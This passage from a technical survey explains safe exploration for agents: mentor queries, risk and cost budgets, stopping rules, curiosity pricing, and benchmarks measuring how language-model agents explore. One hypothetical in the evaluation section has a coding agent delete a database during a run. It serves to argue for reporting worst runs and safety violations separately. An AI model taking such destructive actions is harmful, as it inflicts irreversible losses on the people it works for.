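|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L · d(s, s′)

So if the agent follows advice that the mentor gave in a nearby state, it adds only a little risk. The constant L works like the Lipschitz constant on the walkway, but the agent doesn't need to know it. At each step, the agent does the following:

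1. A learning program that predicts the mentor's choices proposes an action.
2. The agent looks for the most similar earlier state in which it asked because it was somewhere unfamiliar and the mentor chose that same action.
3. If that state is more than ε away, or there is none, the agent asks the mentor and does what the mentor would do.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also asks now and then at random, to train the program.

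The added risk of catastrophe is then at most L · ε · R, where R limits how often the program is wrong. Suppose one number describes each state and the agent runs for a million steps. The 2025 paper then sets ε to 0.001, and R is about 32, ignoring constants and logarithms. The added risk over the million steps is therefore at most about 0.03 · L, and it goes to zero as the planned number of steps grows.

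Plaut and colleagues then prove that an agent with such a limit on risk also earns nearly as much as the mentor. Its regret is at most T + 1 times the limit, so for states described by n numbers, both the regret and the number of questions grow roughly as

T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2))

This grows more slowly than T, so the average regret and the rate of asking both go to zero, but very slowly when n is large. The table again leaves out constants and logarithms.

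| Numbers describing a state | Share of steps with a question, in a million steps | Steps until the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 5 | 32% | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

At one step per second, 10²⁴ steps would take far longer than the age of the universe. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs a perfect measure of how similar two states are, which nobody has for complicated inputs such as camera images. They expect that starting the agent with recorded examples would greatly reduce the number of questions it asks.

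### Poor, slow and absent mentors

All these guarantees are relative to the mentor. If the mentor sometimes walks into traps, the guarantees allow the agent to do so too. A safe but unskilled mentor, such as Mentee's random one, does less harm. According to Plaut and colleagues, Kosoy showed in 2019 that an agent can even approach the best possible reward if its mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. Kosoy's agent tries an action in a state only after seeing the mentor take it there, so the method requires a limited number of states that keep recurring.

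The mentor could also just veto dangerous actions, which would interfere less with a capable agent. Cohen and colleagues prefer this where the mentor can recognise danger. But people avoid many dangerous sequences of actions only because they would never think of trying them, and they might not recognise the danger if an agent proposed one.

All these models assume that the mentor answers before the agent has to act, so they don't cover slow mentors. A surgical robot that waits ten minutes for advice has in effect chosen to do nothing for ten minutes. Asking a slow mentor is safe only if waiting is safe, so the designer still has to establish at least one safe action in advance.

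Without a mentor, the agent again faces the choice between the two doors. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it might learn caution from mistakes that are bad but not fatal, as people do after food poisoning, but their model doesn't include this. Learning this way would work only where dangerous actions resemble less dangerous ones that the agent has already survived.

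## Setting the budget and deciding when to stop

An agent that can tell which actions are safe and which are informative still needs a limit on how much it may explore. It also needs a stopping rule, because it may learn everything it needs long before it reaches that limit.

### Steps, money and time

The simplest exploration budget is a limit on steps, queries or battery use. A designer can often set it by subtracting what the task will need from what is available. If the dock robot's battery holds 20 units and the drive to the farthest room takes 6, the robot can use 14 to find its dock.

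The designer can then check whether 14 units are enough. Each scan or room probe has a yes-or-no result, so it removes at most 1 bit of uncertainty on average. The robot starts with 3 bits, so it needs at least three actions on average. To find out how many more it needs, the designer can try the planned procedure on many buildings drawn from the robot's belief. A robot that scans once and then opens doors in order of probability finds its dock within 9 units of battery in 90% of buildings, and within 13 units in 95%. In the remaining 5%, it has 1 unit left and two unopened rooms. Both are in the same half of the building, so another scan can't distinguish them. The robot has to guess, and it ends up in the wrong room in 2.5% of all buildings.

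A robot that opens doors without scanning never needs more than 14 units of battery, because after seven empty rooms the dock must be in the eighth. Scanning first still uses less battery on average, so the better plan depends on whether the designer wants to save battery or to be certain of the right room within the budget.

For a software agent, the scarce resources are usually money and time, and a designer can often express both in dollars. If a query costs 1 cent and keeps someone waiting for six seconds, and that person's time is worth 30 dollars an hour, the wait costs another 5 cents. Each query then costs 6 cents in total, so a budget of 3 dollars allows 50 queries. A fixed deadline can't be converted into money this way and needs its own limit.

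The exploration budget should not exceed the value of perfect knowledge. If the agent would choose wrongly 10% of the time without exploring, and a wrong choice costs 40 dollars, perfect knowledge would save 4 dollars on average. Spending more than that would lose money on average, even if the agent learned everything.

### Task performance given up

Exploring during a mission usually makes a robot perform the mission less well. For example, a drone can learn how much air drag it will meet by making sharp manoeuvres, but these take time and energy. Engineers call controlling a system while learning about it "dual control". Many control methods add a weighted reward for information to the mission's objective. In *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, Naveed, Agrawal and Panagou (2025) object that too large a weight can make the robot perform the mission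 much worse, while too small a weight suppresses learning.

Their method sets a budget instead, and repeats these steps throughout the mission:

1. Plan a safe way to finish the mission without exploring, which serves as a backup. Also plan detours of various lengths that would reveal more about the unknown quantity and then rejoin the backup.
2. Discard any detour that the robot can't verify as safe.
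3. Discard any detour that would take the planned cost over the budget.
4. Give each remaining detour the score e^(−λT) · Δw, where T is its duration and Δw is how much it should narrow the range of values that the unknown quantity could have. Take the detour with the highest score.
5. If no detour is left, follow the backup.

The score favours early learning, which can improve the rest of the mission. With λ = 0.1 per second, a five-second detour that narrows the range by 2 scores 1.21, while a fifteen-second detour that narrows it by 4 scores 0.89.

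In the 2025 version, the budget B covers the whole mission. A detour is affordable if

cost so far + cost of the backup from here + extra cost of the detour ≤ B

Suppose the drone has accumulated 40 units of cost, the backup would add another 60, and B is 110. A detour that adds 12 units over a stretch where the backup would add 5 brings the total to 107, so the drone may take it. If the detour improves the drag estimate enough for the drone to fly the rest of the mission with 47 units instead of 55, the planned total falls to 99, which leaves 11 units for more exploration.

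*Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives exploration a separate budget. Each detour uses up the amount by which its predicted cost exceeds the backup's, or nothing if its predicted cost is lower, and the total can't exceed the budget. With a budget of 10, the same detour uses up 7 and leaves 3, however much it saves later. This version gives exploration a clearer limit, but the drone can't use those savings to explore more.

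The account records *predicted* costs. If drag is higher than expected and the detour's actual cost is 10 units more than the backup's, the account still shows 7. Naveed and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that bounding the actual extra cost would need further assumptions.

A designer can make the predictions more cautious by simulating each plan under several conditions and using its highest cost, but this doesn't always make the charge more cautious. For example, a detour might cost 14 in a headwind and 10 in a crosswind, while the backup would cost 5 and 12. The difference between the highest costs is 14 − 12 = 2, but in a headwind the detour costs 9 more than the backup. For a pessimistic charge, a designer should subtract the backup's cost from the detour's within each simulated condition and then take the largest difference.

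### Risk

A risk budget limits the probability that exploration ends in serious harm. The probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate probabilities (the union bound). A designer who accepts a total risk of 1% over 200 probes can therefore allow 0.005% for each probe, whether or not the risks are independent.

The agent can also divide its risk budget unevenly. It can subtract each action's risk from the remaining budget and save a larger share for a probe that would teach it a lot. The 5% chance of a fatal fall at the dock robot's end door would exceed the whole budget.

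When the dangers have a common cause, the union bound can be much too strict. Suppose a bridge has a 0.5% chance of being too weak for the robot, but will hold every time if it is strong enough. The total risk of 200 crossings is then 0.5%, while the union bound adds 0.5% for each crossing and gives 100%. The agent should count this risk against its budget once, before the first crossing. It has to count the risk of every crossing only if each one has its own independent chance of failure.

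Very small risk limits widen an agent's safety bounds only moderately. For a normal distribution, a lower bound that fails 1% of the time lies 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, and one that fails 0.005% of the time lies 3.89 below. On the raised walkway, where the robot had measured a margin of 2.0 in cell 1, the stricter limit lowers that cell's bound from 1.52 to 1.21, which is still high enough to open cell 2. However, this calculation relies on the far tail of the distribution, where the agent has almost no data to check its model against.

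#### Tracking a safety budget

Some harm builds up gradually, like wear on a motor, so the agent can keep account of it while it acts. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, do this with a method called SOOPER. The agent starts with a trusted policy, which may come from recorded data or a simulator and is safe but not very good at the task. At each step t, the agent may take its own exploratory action a in state s if

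C + γᵗ · Q(s, a) < d

Here C is the harm so far, d is the safety budget, and γ is a discount factor that gives later harm less weight, including the harm counted in C. Q(s, a) is a pessimistic estimate of future harm if the agent takes action a and the trusted policy acts from then on. If the sum reaches d, the trusted policy chooses the action instead.

Suppose d = 1, γ = 0.9, and the agent has accumulated 0.4 units of harm by step 10. An action with Q = 1.2 brings the sum to 0.4 + 0.349 × 1.2 = 0.82, so the agent may take it. An action with Q = 2 brings it to 1.10, which exceeds d, so the trusted policy takes over. This account uses the actual harm from past steps and predictions only for future steps, unlike the account for the drone.

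To keep Q pessimistic, Wendl and colleagues add a penalty at every predicted step based on the model's uncertainty there. As the model improves, the penalty shrinks and the same budget leaves more room for exploration. The agent practises in its own model of the environment, where an attempt ends as soon as the trusted policy would have to take over. The agent then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the trusted policy would have earned. This encourages the agent to look for behaviour that earns more without using up the safety budget.

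Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent stays within the budget in every episode, but as with ActSafe, the budget limits only *expected* harm. The proof requires a trusted policy that is safe and a known bound on a norm that measures how complicated the robot's motion can be. Fiedler and colleagues found that nobody could justify a bound on this kind of norm from ordinary engineering knowledge.

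### Spending a budget over a sequence of actions

If every measurement uses the same amount of the budget and the agent can take k of them, a simple approach is to keep choosing the measurement that adds the most expected information to those already chosen. This greedy method obtains at least 63% of the information in the best possible set of k measurements, provided that an extra measurement never reduces the total (monotonicity) and adds less the more measurements the agent has already chosen (submodularity). Arora's (2018) thesis on drones, *Safe Data Gathering in Physical Spaces*, cites earlier work by Krause showing that information gain has both properties.

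A small example shows where the 63% figure comes from. Suppose the best five measurements would together provide 10 bits. At least one of them must provide 2 bits or more by itself, and the greedy choice is at least as good. This leaves a gap of at most 8 bits to the best set. Taking the same five measurements would close that gap, so the next greedy choice closes at least a fifth of it. After five choices, the gap is at most 10 × 0.8⁵ = 3.3 bits, and the agent has at least 6.7 bits. With k measurements, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the best total. This is always less than 1/e, or about 37%, so the agent gets at least about 63%.

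Information gain doesn't always have diminishing returns. In the dock robot's corridor, a scan reveals more once the lamp is on. Returns do diminish if the agent's measurements are independent once the truth is known and no action changes what the others reveal. Even then, the 63% guarantee applies to a list of measurements that the agent fixes in advance. An agent that chooses each measurement after seeing the last result needs a stronger condition for the same guarantee.

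When actions use different amounts of the budget, choosing the one that yields the most information per unit, as the dock robot did, has no such guarantee. With a budget of 10 units, the agent would choose an action that yields 0.2 bits for 1 unit over one that yields 1.5 bits for 10, and would then have too little left for the second. The agent can avoid this by comparing the whole greedy plan with the best single action that fits the budget and using whichever yields more. This guarantees at least half of 63%, or about 32%, of the best possible total.

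#### Why travel breaks the guarantee

A drone also uses part of its budget to travel between measurements, and how much it uses depends on where it is. Arora considers a drone that searches a flooded region for survivors and can fly only 1 km. He notes that the greedy guarantee depends on two properties, neither of which holds under a travel budget, and that drones which always head for the most promising place can end up flying back and forth.

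For example, a drone might have six places to visit along a straight river, at 100, 200 and 300 metres to its west and east. From nearest to farthest, the western places are worth 2.0, 1.8 and 1.6 bits, and the eastern ones 1.9, 1.7 and 1.5. If the drone always flies to the most informative unvisited place, it alternates between west and east, and after four visits it has flown 1,000 metres and gathered 7.4 bits. If it flies to the western end and then straight to the eastern end, it visits all six places in 900 metres and gathers 10.5 bits.

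Dividing each gain by the distance would fix this route, but it fails on others. Suppose one place 100 metres to the west is worth 1 bit, and ten places between 900 and 990 metres to the east are worth 1 bit each. The drone goes west because the nearby place has the best ratio. It then has 900 metres left, but the nearest eastern place is 1,000 metres away, so it gathers 1 bit instead of the 10 it could have gathered by going east. The drone must fly 900 metres to reach the eastern cluster but only 90 more to visit all of it, so the information gained per metre increases at first instead of diminishing.

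Height complicates the choice further because a drone can climb to see a large area in little detail before it flies down for a closer look. In one of Arora's examples, a drone has to find a car on a grid, and climbing reveals the car's position but gives no direct reward. A common shortcut solves the problem separately for each possible position of the car and averages the results. Each of these separate problems treats the car's position as known, so climbing has no value in any of them. The shortcut scores 34.1 points on average, compared with 96 for a planner that accounts for how the drone's belief will change.

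Arora splits route planning into choosing which places to visit and choosing their order. His algorithm, Randomized Anytime Orienteering, starts with a random set of places and uses a standard route planner to find a short path through them. It then repeatedly adds or removes one place at random and recalculates the path. It keeps the most informative route that stays within the budget, so the drone can stop the search at any time and use the best route found so far. The method works only if the information from a set of places doesn't depend on the order of the visits.

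Given enough restarts, the algorithm almost certainly finds the best route, but it can be slow when few routes are good. In a test with three valuable places and just enough budget to visit them all, it reached only about 66% of the best total. Arora therefore made a second version that selects valuable places more often and adds others close to the route. He reports that this version solved standard test problems more than ten times as fast as the best earlier methods.

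### Stopping before the budget runs out

The simplest stopping rule is to stop when no available action has an expected information gain above a threshold τ. As with Inq, the agent's total expected gain cannot exceed the entropy of its starting belief, H(b₀), so the average number of steps on which it expects to gain at least τ is at most H(b₀)/τ. With 3 bits of uncertainty and a threshold of 0.1 bits, the dock robot would explore for at most 30 steps on average. In BayesExp, by contrast, the threshold shrinks to zero, so further exploration always remains possible.

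The argument fails if the environment keeps changing, because new uncertainty keeps appearing. It also fails for a continuous quantity, which would take infinitely many bits to specify exactly, so the designer has to choose an accuracy that is good enough.

Even when a threshold works as intended, it doesn't account for what the information is for. A robot with a threshold would keep reading nameplates as long as they contained enough bits, and it would stop examining the lamp too early. A better test is whether knowing more could improve the robot's later decisions enough to justify the effort of finding out.

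Suppose a dock robot assigns a 95% probability to the dock being in room 1 and 5% to room 8. Driving into the wrong room would strand it, and docking successfully is worth 10 units of battery. Driving into room 1 now is worth 9.5 units on average, and knowing the dock's location for certain would raise this to 10, so more information is worth at most 0.5 units. Every action uses at least 1 unit, so the robot should stop exploring and dock.

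If successful docking is worth 100 units, perfect knowledge is worth 5, so the robot should open door 1, which provides that knowledge for 2 units. The robot's uncertainty is 0.29 bits in both cases, so no threshold in bits could give the right answer in both.

The agent should certainly stop if perfect knowledge would be worth less than the smallest amount of budget any action would use. If perfect knowledge would be worth more, the agent still has to find out whether any available action is worthwhile. Looking only one step ahead can make it stop too soon, so an exact answer requires working backwards from the end of the search.

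### Working backwards through three boxes

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) studies language-model agents that must give up some reward to get information, and it uses a problem small enough to solve exactly. One of several boxes contains a prize worth 1. The agent can verify a box to learn for certain whether it holds the prize, or commit to a box and end the game. Each verification multiplies the eventual reward by a discount γ between 0 and 1.

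Let the three boxes have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and let γ be 0.9. The calculation starts at the end:

1. If only one box is left, the prize must be in it, so committing is worth 1.
2. If box 1 has turned out to be empty, box 2 has a probability of 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. Committing to it is worth 0.75. Verifying it always reveals where the prize is and is worth 0.9, so the agent should verify.
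3. At the start, committing to box 1 is worth 0.6. Verifying it finds the prize with probability 0.6 and otherwise leads to step 2, so it is worth 0.9 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.864.

The agent should therefore verify box 1. If γ is 0.65 instead, verifying box 2 in step 2 is worth 0.65, so the agent would commit at that point, which is worth 0.75. Verifying box 1 at the start is then worth 0.65 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75) = 0.585. Committing immediately is worth 0.600, so the agent should commit without verifying any box.

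| Discount γ | Commit to box 1 now | Verify box 1 first | Best action after finding box 1 empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.600 | 0.931 | Verify box 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.600 | 0.864 | Verify box 2 |
| 0.80 | 0.600 | 0.736 | Verify box 2 |
| 0.70 | 0.600 | 0.630 | Commit to box 2 |
| 0.65 | 0.600 | 0.585 | Commit to box 2 |
| 0.50 | 0.600 | 0.450 | Commit to box 2 |

In their main text, Ding and colleagues give a shorter rule: commit if the likeliest box has a probability above γ, and otherwise verify it. The rule is exact for two boxes, because a single check shows which box is right, so verifying is always worth γ. With three or more boxes, it can make the agent verify too often. In one case with γ = 0.65, the likeliest box has a probability of 0.6, so the rule recommends verifying even though committing is worth more.

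The algorithm and proof in their appendix use the full calculation. If q is the probability of the likeliest box and V′ is the value of the game once that box has turned out to be empty, then

V = max{ q, γ · [q + (1 − q) · V′] }

The agent should commit when q is at least γV′/(1 − γ + γV′), which is 0.582 when γ = 0.65 and V′ = 0.75. The short rule uses γ as the threshold, which ignores that the agent may still be unsure after an empty box. That uncertainty makes V′ less than 1 and checking less valuable, so a q above γ is always enough to commit, but a lower q can be enough too.

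A discount is suitable when delay makes the whole result less useful. When checks use up battery or money, subtracting a fixed amount c per check is more natural, and the second option in the formula becomes q + (1 − q) · V′ − c. With c = 0.1, verifying box 1 first is worth 0.86, almost the same as with a discount of 0.9.

The calculation also depends on accurate probabilities. An agent that wrongly gave box 1 a probability of 95% would commit to it immediately at γ = 0.9 and earn 0.6 on average instead of 0.864.

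#### Tests, program runs and searches

In another of Ding and colleagues' tasks, an agent has to read a data file without knowing three details of its format. It can test each detail separately, or guess all three and run its program. Tests and runs have separate discounts. If one run counts as ρ tests, its discount is the test's discount raised to the power ρ.

Suppose the agent guesses each of the three details correctly two thirds of the time, so it gets all three right 30% of the time. Suppose also that each test has a discount of 0.9. If a run has the same discount, making all three tests and then running the program is worth 0.9⁴ = 0.656, while running it at once and making the tests only if it fails is worth 0.682. If a run has the discount of four tests, 0.9⁴, testing first is worth 0.478 and running first only 0.415. An agent that always uses the same order will therefore choose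 the worse one for some run discounts.

An agent can answer a factual question from memory or search for information first. Searching is worthwhile if γ times the chance of answering correctly after a search is at least the chance of answering correctly from memory. For example, an agent that is correct 30% of the time from memory and 60% of the time after a search should search if γ is 0.5 or more.

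### Putting a price on curiosity

Working backwards becomes impractical when actions can have many different results. A rougher method is to give each bit of information a fixed price and stop when no action is worth its cost. Active inference, a theory from computational neuroscience, leads to a rule of this kind. It represents goals, as Millidge and colleagues do, by a distribution over outcomes, p(y), which gives preferred outcomes higher probabilities. The agent chooses the action x that minimises its expected free energy:

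G(x) = −I(s; y | x) − E[log p(y)]

Here I(s; y | x) is the expected information gain about an unknown quantity s. The other term is low when the agent expects outcomes it prefers.

Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Pragmatic Curiosity*, turn this into a practical rule. They let h(y) be the cost of outcome y, and they make the preference for y proportional to e^(−h(y)/β). The term −log p(y) then equals h(y)/β plus a constant. Multiplying everything by −β and dropping the constant gives a score for the agent to maximise:

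β · I(s; y | x) − E[h(y)]

When information is measured in bits, the curiosity coefficient β is the number of units of cost the agent will accept to gain one bit. A high β also means that the agent's preferences are nearly flat, so bad outcomes matter less to it. The derivation uses the agent's belief in place of the truth, so a wrong model distorts these scores as it does any estimate of information gain.

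For the dock robot, let h be battery use, and let the robot stop when no scan or probe has a positive score. At β = 1.5, even the first scan scores 1.5 × 0.531 − 1 = −0.20, so the robot never explores. At β = 2.2, it scans once and then stops, because a further scan scores −0.54 and opening a favoured door scores −0.31. It has used battery on a scan that it doesn't follow up, and no room is more than 22.5% likely to contain the dock. At β = 3, it keeps exploring until it finds the dock.

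The robot still needs its safety limit to keep it away from the end door. At β = 3, the door's 2.85 bits are worth 8.55 units of battery. Ignoring the battery used, the door therefore has a positive score unless the designer counts the loss of the robot as at least 171 units.

#### How much curiosity is enough

In *Curiosity is Knowledge*, Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026) prove a result about how large β has to be. At every step, they require

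β ≥ min over x of E[h(y)] / I(s; y | x)

so at least one available action must be worth its expected cost. For the dock robot, the minimum is 1.88 units per bit at the start, because a scan yields 0.531 bits for 1 unit. After the first scan it rises to 2.60, the price of a bit from opening a favoured door. It never goes higher while the robot is still searching, so any β above 2.60 is enough to keep the robot going until it finds the dock.

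The theorem concerns agents that choose among a set of possible explanations, one of which is true. If the starting entropy H₀ is finite and β is always high enough, the expected probability that the agent still gives to wrong explanations falls to ε or less after

T ≥ β_max · H₀ / (A · ε)

steps, where β_max is the largest coefficient it has used. The number A measures how much higher the expected cost would be under the wrong explanations than under the true one. With enough curiosity, the information from each action, priced at β, is worth at least the action's expected cost. That cost is in turn at least A times the probability the agent gives to wrong explanations. The total information is limited to H₀, so this probability cannot stay high for long.

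With β_max = 2.6, H₀ = 3 bits, A = 0.5 and ε = 5%, the theorem gives a limit of 312 steps. In the dock example, an action uses the same amount of battery wherever the dock is, so A is zero and the theorem gives no limit, even though the robot finds its dock in a few steps. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing what learning depends on than for setting a budget.

Too much curiosity is also a problem. The limit on T grows in proportion to β_max. Li and colleagues prove a second limit, on the agent's total regret, which is how much worse its results are than the best possible ones. One part of this second limit also grows in proportion to β_max, and another part adds up the errors in the agent's estimate of costs. If this estimate is wrong by the same amount at every step, the second limit grows in proportion to time and no longer guarantees that the agent's average results approach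 the best possible.

A designer can't set the smallest sufficient β in advance, because it depends on the agent's changing belief. *Pragmatic Curiosity* describes a program that adjusts β using the information and costs of the available actions, and lowers it as the uncertainty that matters for the decision falls. Li and colleagues tested the program on three tasks in which an agent had to locate a chemical plume and choose a response. They report that it had the lowest final expected loss in two tasks and the lowest actual loss in the third.

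Lowering β over time can conflict with the theorem's condition, which requires a higher β whenever information becomes scarce relative to expected cost. The two are compatible if the expected cost falls at least as fast as the information, which can happen when the cost comes from mistakes the agent is learning to avoid. But a scan uses 1 unit of battery however much the dock robot already knows, so the condition requires an ever higher β as the robot becomes more certain. The designer should let the robot stop once β exceeds what a bit is worth to the task.

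## Measuring how well an agent explores

An agent uses its own belief to calculate how much it has learned, so the result can't show whether that belief is accurate. In a test, the evaluator usually knows the true environment and can check the belief against it.

### What to record

The evaluator can measure learning in bits using b(θ*), the probability that the agent gives to the true environment θ*. The agent still lacks −log₂ b(θ*) bits of information. For the dock robot, this value starts at 3 bits and is zero when the robot is certain that θ* is the true environment.

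The agent's entropy can fall while this number rises. This can happen to the robot whose damaged scanner is right 60% of the time instead of the assumed 90%. If its first two scans agree, its entropy falls from 3 to 2.1 bits, so it calculates a gain of 0.9 bits. But agreeing scans point to the wrong half of the building 31% of the time, and the robot then gives the true room a probability of only 0.3%. On average across all agreeing pairs, it now lacks 3.97 bits, almost one more than before it scanned.

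Language models and many other agents don't keep a probability for every possible environment. The evaluator can instead ask them for predictions and measure the error, but the result depends on the questions. For example, an agent that has read every nameplate will do well if the questions are about nameplates.

Coverage, the share of places or states the agent has visited, is easy to count but rises even when a visit is useless. A dock robot that opens all eight doors has complete coverage after using 16 units of battery. One that scans first and stops when it finds the dock has lower coverage but uses 6.8 units on average. Coverage also depends on which places are included in the total. In the Mars test, SafeMDP covered 80% of the area the rover could safely reach. Measured against the whole map, the rover would have scored lower for staying out of the crater.

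Later task success shows whether exploration was useful, but luck can hide the difference between explorers. One scan raises the dock robot's chance of picking the right room only from 12.5% to 22.5%. In a test with 20 buildings, a robot that didn't explore has about a 26% chance of doing at least as well as one that scanned once. An agent can also explore well and then fail for another reason, such as getting stuck in a doorway.

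Dividing the resources used by any of these results gives a measure of efficiency, which tends to favour agents that stop early. A dock robot that scans once and stops uses 1.88 units of battery per bit but doesn't find its dock. A robot that scans once and then opens doors until it finds the dock uses 2.27 units per bit.

An agent can have a low average cost even if one of its runs goes badly wrong. Suppose one coding agent spends 5 dollars in each of 100 runs. Another spends 2 dollars in each of 99 runs, but in the remaining run it deletes a database, and rebuilding it brings the cost of that run to 250 dollars. The second agent still has the lower average, at 4.48 dollars. The evaluator should therefore also report the worst run, and record safety violations separately from other costs.

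Each violation needs a severity rating, and the reversibility classes for software actions can serve as the scale. Acting without permission needs its own column because the scale doesn't cover permission.

A few runs without a violation are weak evidence that an agent explores safely. If an agent commits no violation in n independent runs, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that its true violation rate is below about 3/n. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a violation.

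### A fair comparison

1. Give every explorer the same environments, starting knowledge and budget. Charge for everything that uses up the budget, including travel and failed actions.
2. Include an agent that draws its actions at random from the same safe set. If the random agent has no safety filter, an explorer may beat it only because the filter kept the explorer out of traps.
3. Include an agent that doesn't explore and one that knows the truth from the start. If they score N and F, an explorer with score S has achieved (S − N)/(F − N) of the possible improvement. For a dock robot that scans once, this is (22.5 − 12.5)/(100 − 12.5), or 11%.
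4. Repeat the test with several budget sizes.
5. When the budget runs out, give each explorer's records to the same program, the executor, and have it perform the task. Otherwise a good planner can make up for poor exploration.
6. Run each explorer many times and report every run.
7. Report safety violations beside the score, by severity, and don't subtract them from it.

The fourth step matters because the ranking can change with the budget. With 5 units of battery, a dock robot that scans once, opens two doors and then picks a room is right 67.5% of the time. A robot that only opens doors can also open two, but is right 37.5% of the time. With 14 units, the robot that only opens doors does slightly better, because it is then certain to find the dock.

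A fixed executor can introduce its own bias if one explorer's records happen to suit it better. Repeating the test with a second executor would show whether the ranking depends on the executor.

### Does the agent choose good observations?

*ExplorationBench* (2026) uses a similar protocol. In one of its two environments, language models receive a misleading manual for an invented programming language with 31 rules to discover. For example, the language silently alters numbers, so an instruction to print 100 prints 127. In each of four rounds, a model writes test programs and sees their output. After each round, a copy of the conversation must solve 70 new tasks without access to the environment.

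The best run, by Claude Opus 5, improved from 3.8% to 89.0%. Models that had the same number of turns but saw no output scored between 0.5% and 11.0%, and randomised probes barely helped. Nine of the ten models did worse when they were given the probes from their own best run instead of choosing again. This suggests that a probe is most useful when it tests what the model suspects at that moment.

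However, the comparison favours free choice, because its score is the best of three runs, while each control was run only once. Kimi K3's final scores in its three runs ranged from 5.7% to 79.0%. With that much variation, a repeat of the best run would probably score lower even if choosing the probes made no difference.

#### Paying for precision

In many experiments, the agent also has to decide how accurate an observation needs to be. *MAD Physics* (Jain, Bennani and colleagues, 2026) tests this with three simulated systems: bodies moving under gravity, a fluid, and two quantum particles. The physical laws are often altered so that the agent can't rely on what it already knows. For the bodies and the fluid, the agent has a budget of 200 units. In the quantum system, measuring the particles disturbs them, so the agent gets five trials from the same starting state, with 30 units for each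 trial.

Each reading uses one of three amounts of the budget. The table shows how many bits per unit of budget a reading would provide about a quantity whose standard deviation σ is 1 or 0.01, using the formula from the raised walkway example, ½ log₂(1 + σ²/ν²).

| Price | Noise (standard deviation) | Bits per unit if σ = 1 | Bits per unit if σ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 1.66 | 0.004 |
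| 5 | 0.01 | 1.33 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

An agent that maximises bits of information per unit of budget would start with readings that use little of it and take precise ones once it had a rough idea of the answer.

After the measuring phase, the agent predicts the state of the system at five later moments. Jain and colleagues compared four Gemini models under two sets of instructions, one of which told the agent to choose the observation with the highest expected information gain per unit of cost. With those instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's prediction error fell in all six versions of the gravity task, in one case from 38.72 to 0.49. Gemini 3 Flash, which had much lower errors without them, did worse in four of the six. The instructions also explained how to form and update hypotheses, so the improvements may come from better reasoning rather than better measurements.

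A no-exploration baseline would make these errors easier to interpret. The error in the gravity task is a fraction of the diagonal of the box that contains the bodies, so an error of 38.72 means the agent predicted positions far outside the box. If a body is equally likely to be anywhere in the box, always guessing the centre gives an error of at most about 0.29. The lowest error any agent achieved was also 0.29, by Gemini 3 Flash under ordinary physics. The results therefore don't show that even the best agent learned anything useful from its 200 units.

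#### More probes or better ones

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in an environment that changes. In each of 256 episodes, the agent chooses among four actions in a series of cases, such as whether to reschedule a factory order. Each case consists of eight numbers, three of which determine the best action. Before each of 12 batches of cases, the agent may invent up to 16 cases and see how well each action would do. These probes carry no penalty, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent knows when to stop. Midway through, without warning, a different number replaces one of the three that matter, and another reverses its effect.

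On the benchmark's main scale, choosing actions at random scores 0 on average and always choosing the best action scores 100. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest, with 67. Across eight models, the score correlated strongly (0.92) with the number of different probes.

More probing would not necessarily improve a given model. Wang and colleagues also required seven of the models to probe before every batch. In a separate condition, they kept cases in the agent's context after it had decided them, instead of removing them. The table shows four of the models.

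| Model | Probes, own choice | Score | Probes, forced | Score | Score with past cases kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 99 | 61.9 | 120 | 54.0 | 66.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 113 | 52.9 | 133 | 53.3 | 70.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23 | 35.1 | 68 | 32.3 | 51.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 8.1 | 20 | 4.1 | 13.8 |

Across the seven models, forced probing raised the average number of probes from 43 to 63, but the average score fell by 1.4 points, which could be due to chance. Keeping past cases raised the score by 10.3 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models can learn from good evidence but are poor at choosing it, though they acknowledge they did not measure the quality of the probes directly. A control with the same number of random probes would help test this explanation.

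An average over the whole episode also hides how an agent responds to the change. The six stronger models lost about 27 points on average in the first batch after the change, and none of them fully recovered by the end.

### Does the agent use what it has seen?

An agent can collect the right evidence and still not learn from it. In one of Wang and colleagues' episodes, GPT-6 Sol worked out that a falling production rate called for a stronger response. The rule then reversed. Sol ran two probes that differed only in the trend of the production rate, and the results showed that a rising rate now favoured the stronger response. But in the next batch Sol chose the strongest action for a line whose production was falling sharply, and its final report still stated the old rule. A measure of the information in Sol's observations would have given the two probes a high score, even though Sol learned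 nothing from them.

Agents also sometimes fail to apply rules they know. In ExplorationBench's programming environment, models solved only 73.4% of the tasks for which they had correctly stated every required rule.

*What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents Task2Quiz, which scores an agent's knowledge and task success separately. It uses 30 text-based game worlds of 3 to 20 rooms, with 224 tasks and 1,967 questions in total. The agent first carries out tasks that together take it to every reachable room and object. It then answers questions such as where the apple is or which key fits a lock.

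The two scores can differ widely. GPT-5.1 completed 69% of the tasks and answered 50% of the questions correctly, while Qwen3-32B completed 34% and answered 59% correctly. How an agent stores its experience also matters. Liu and colleagues combined three models with three memory programs, and in all nine combinations the agent completed fewer tasks than when it kept its full history.

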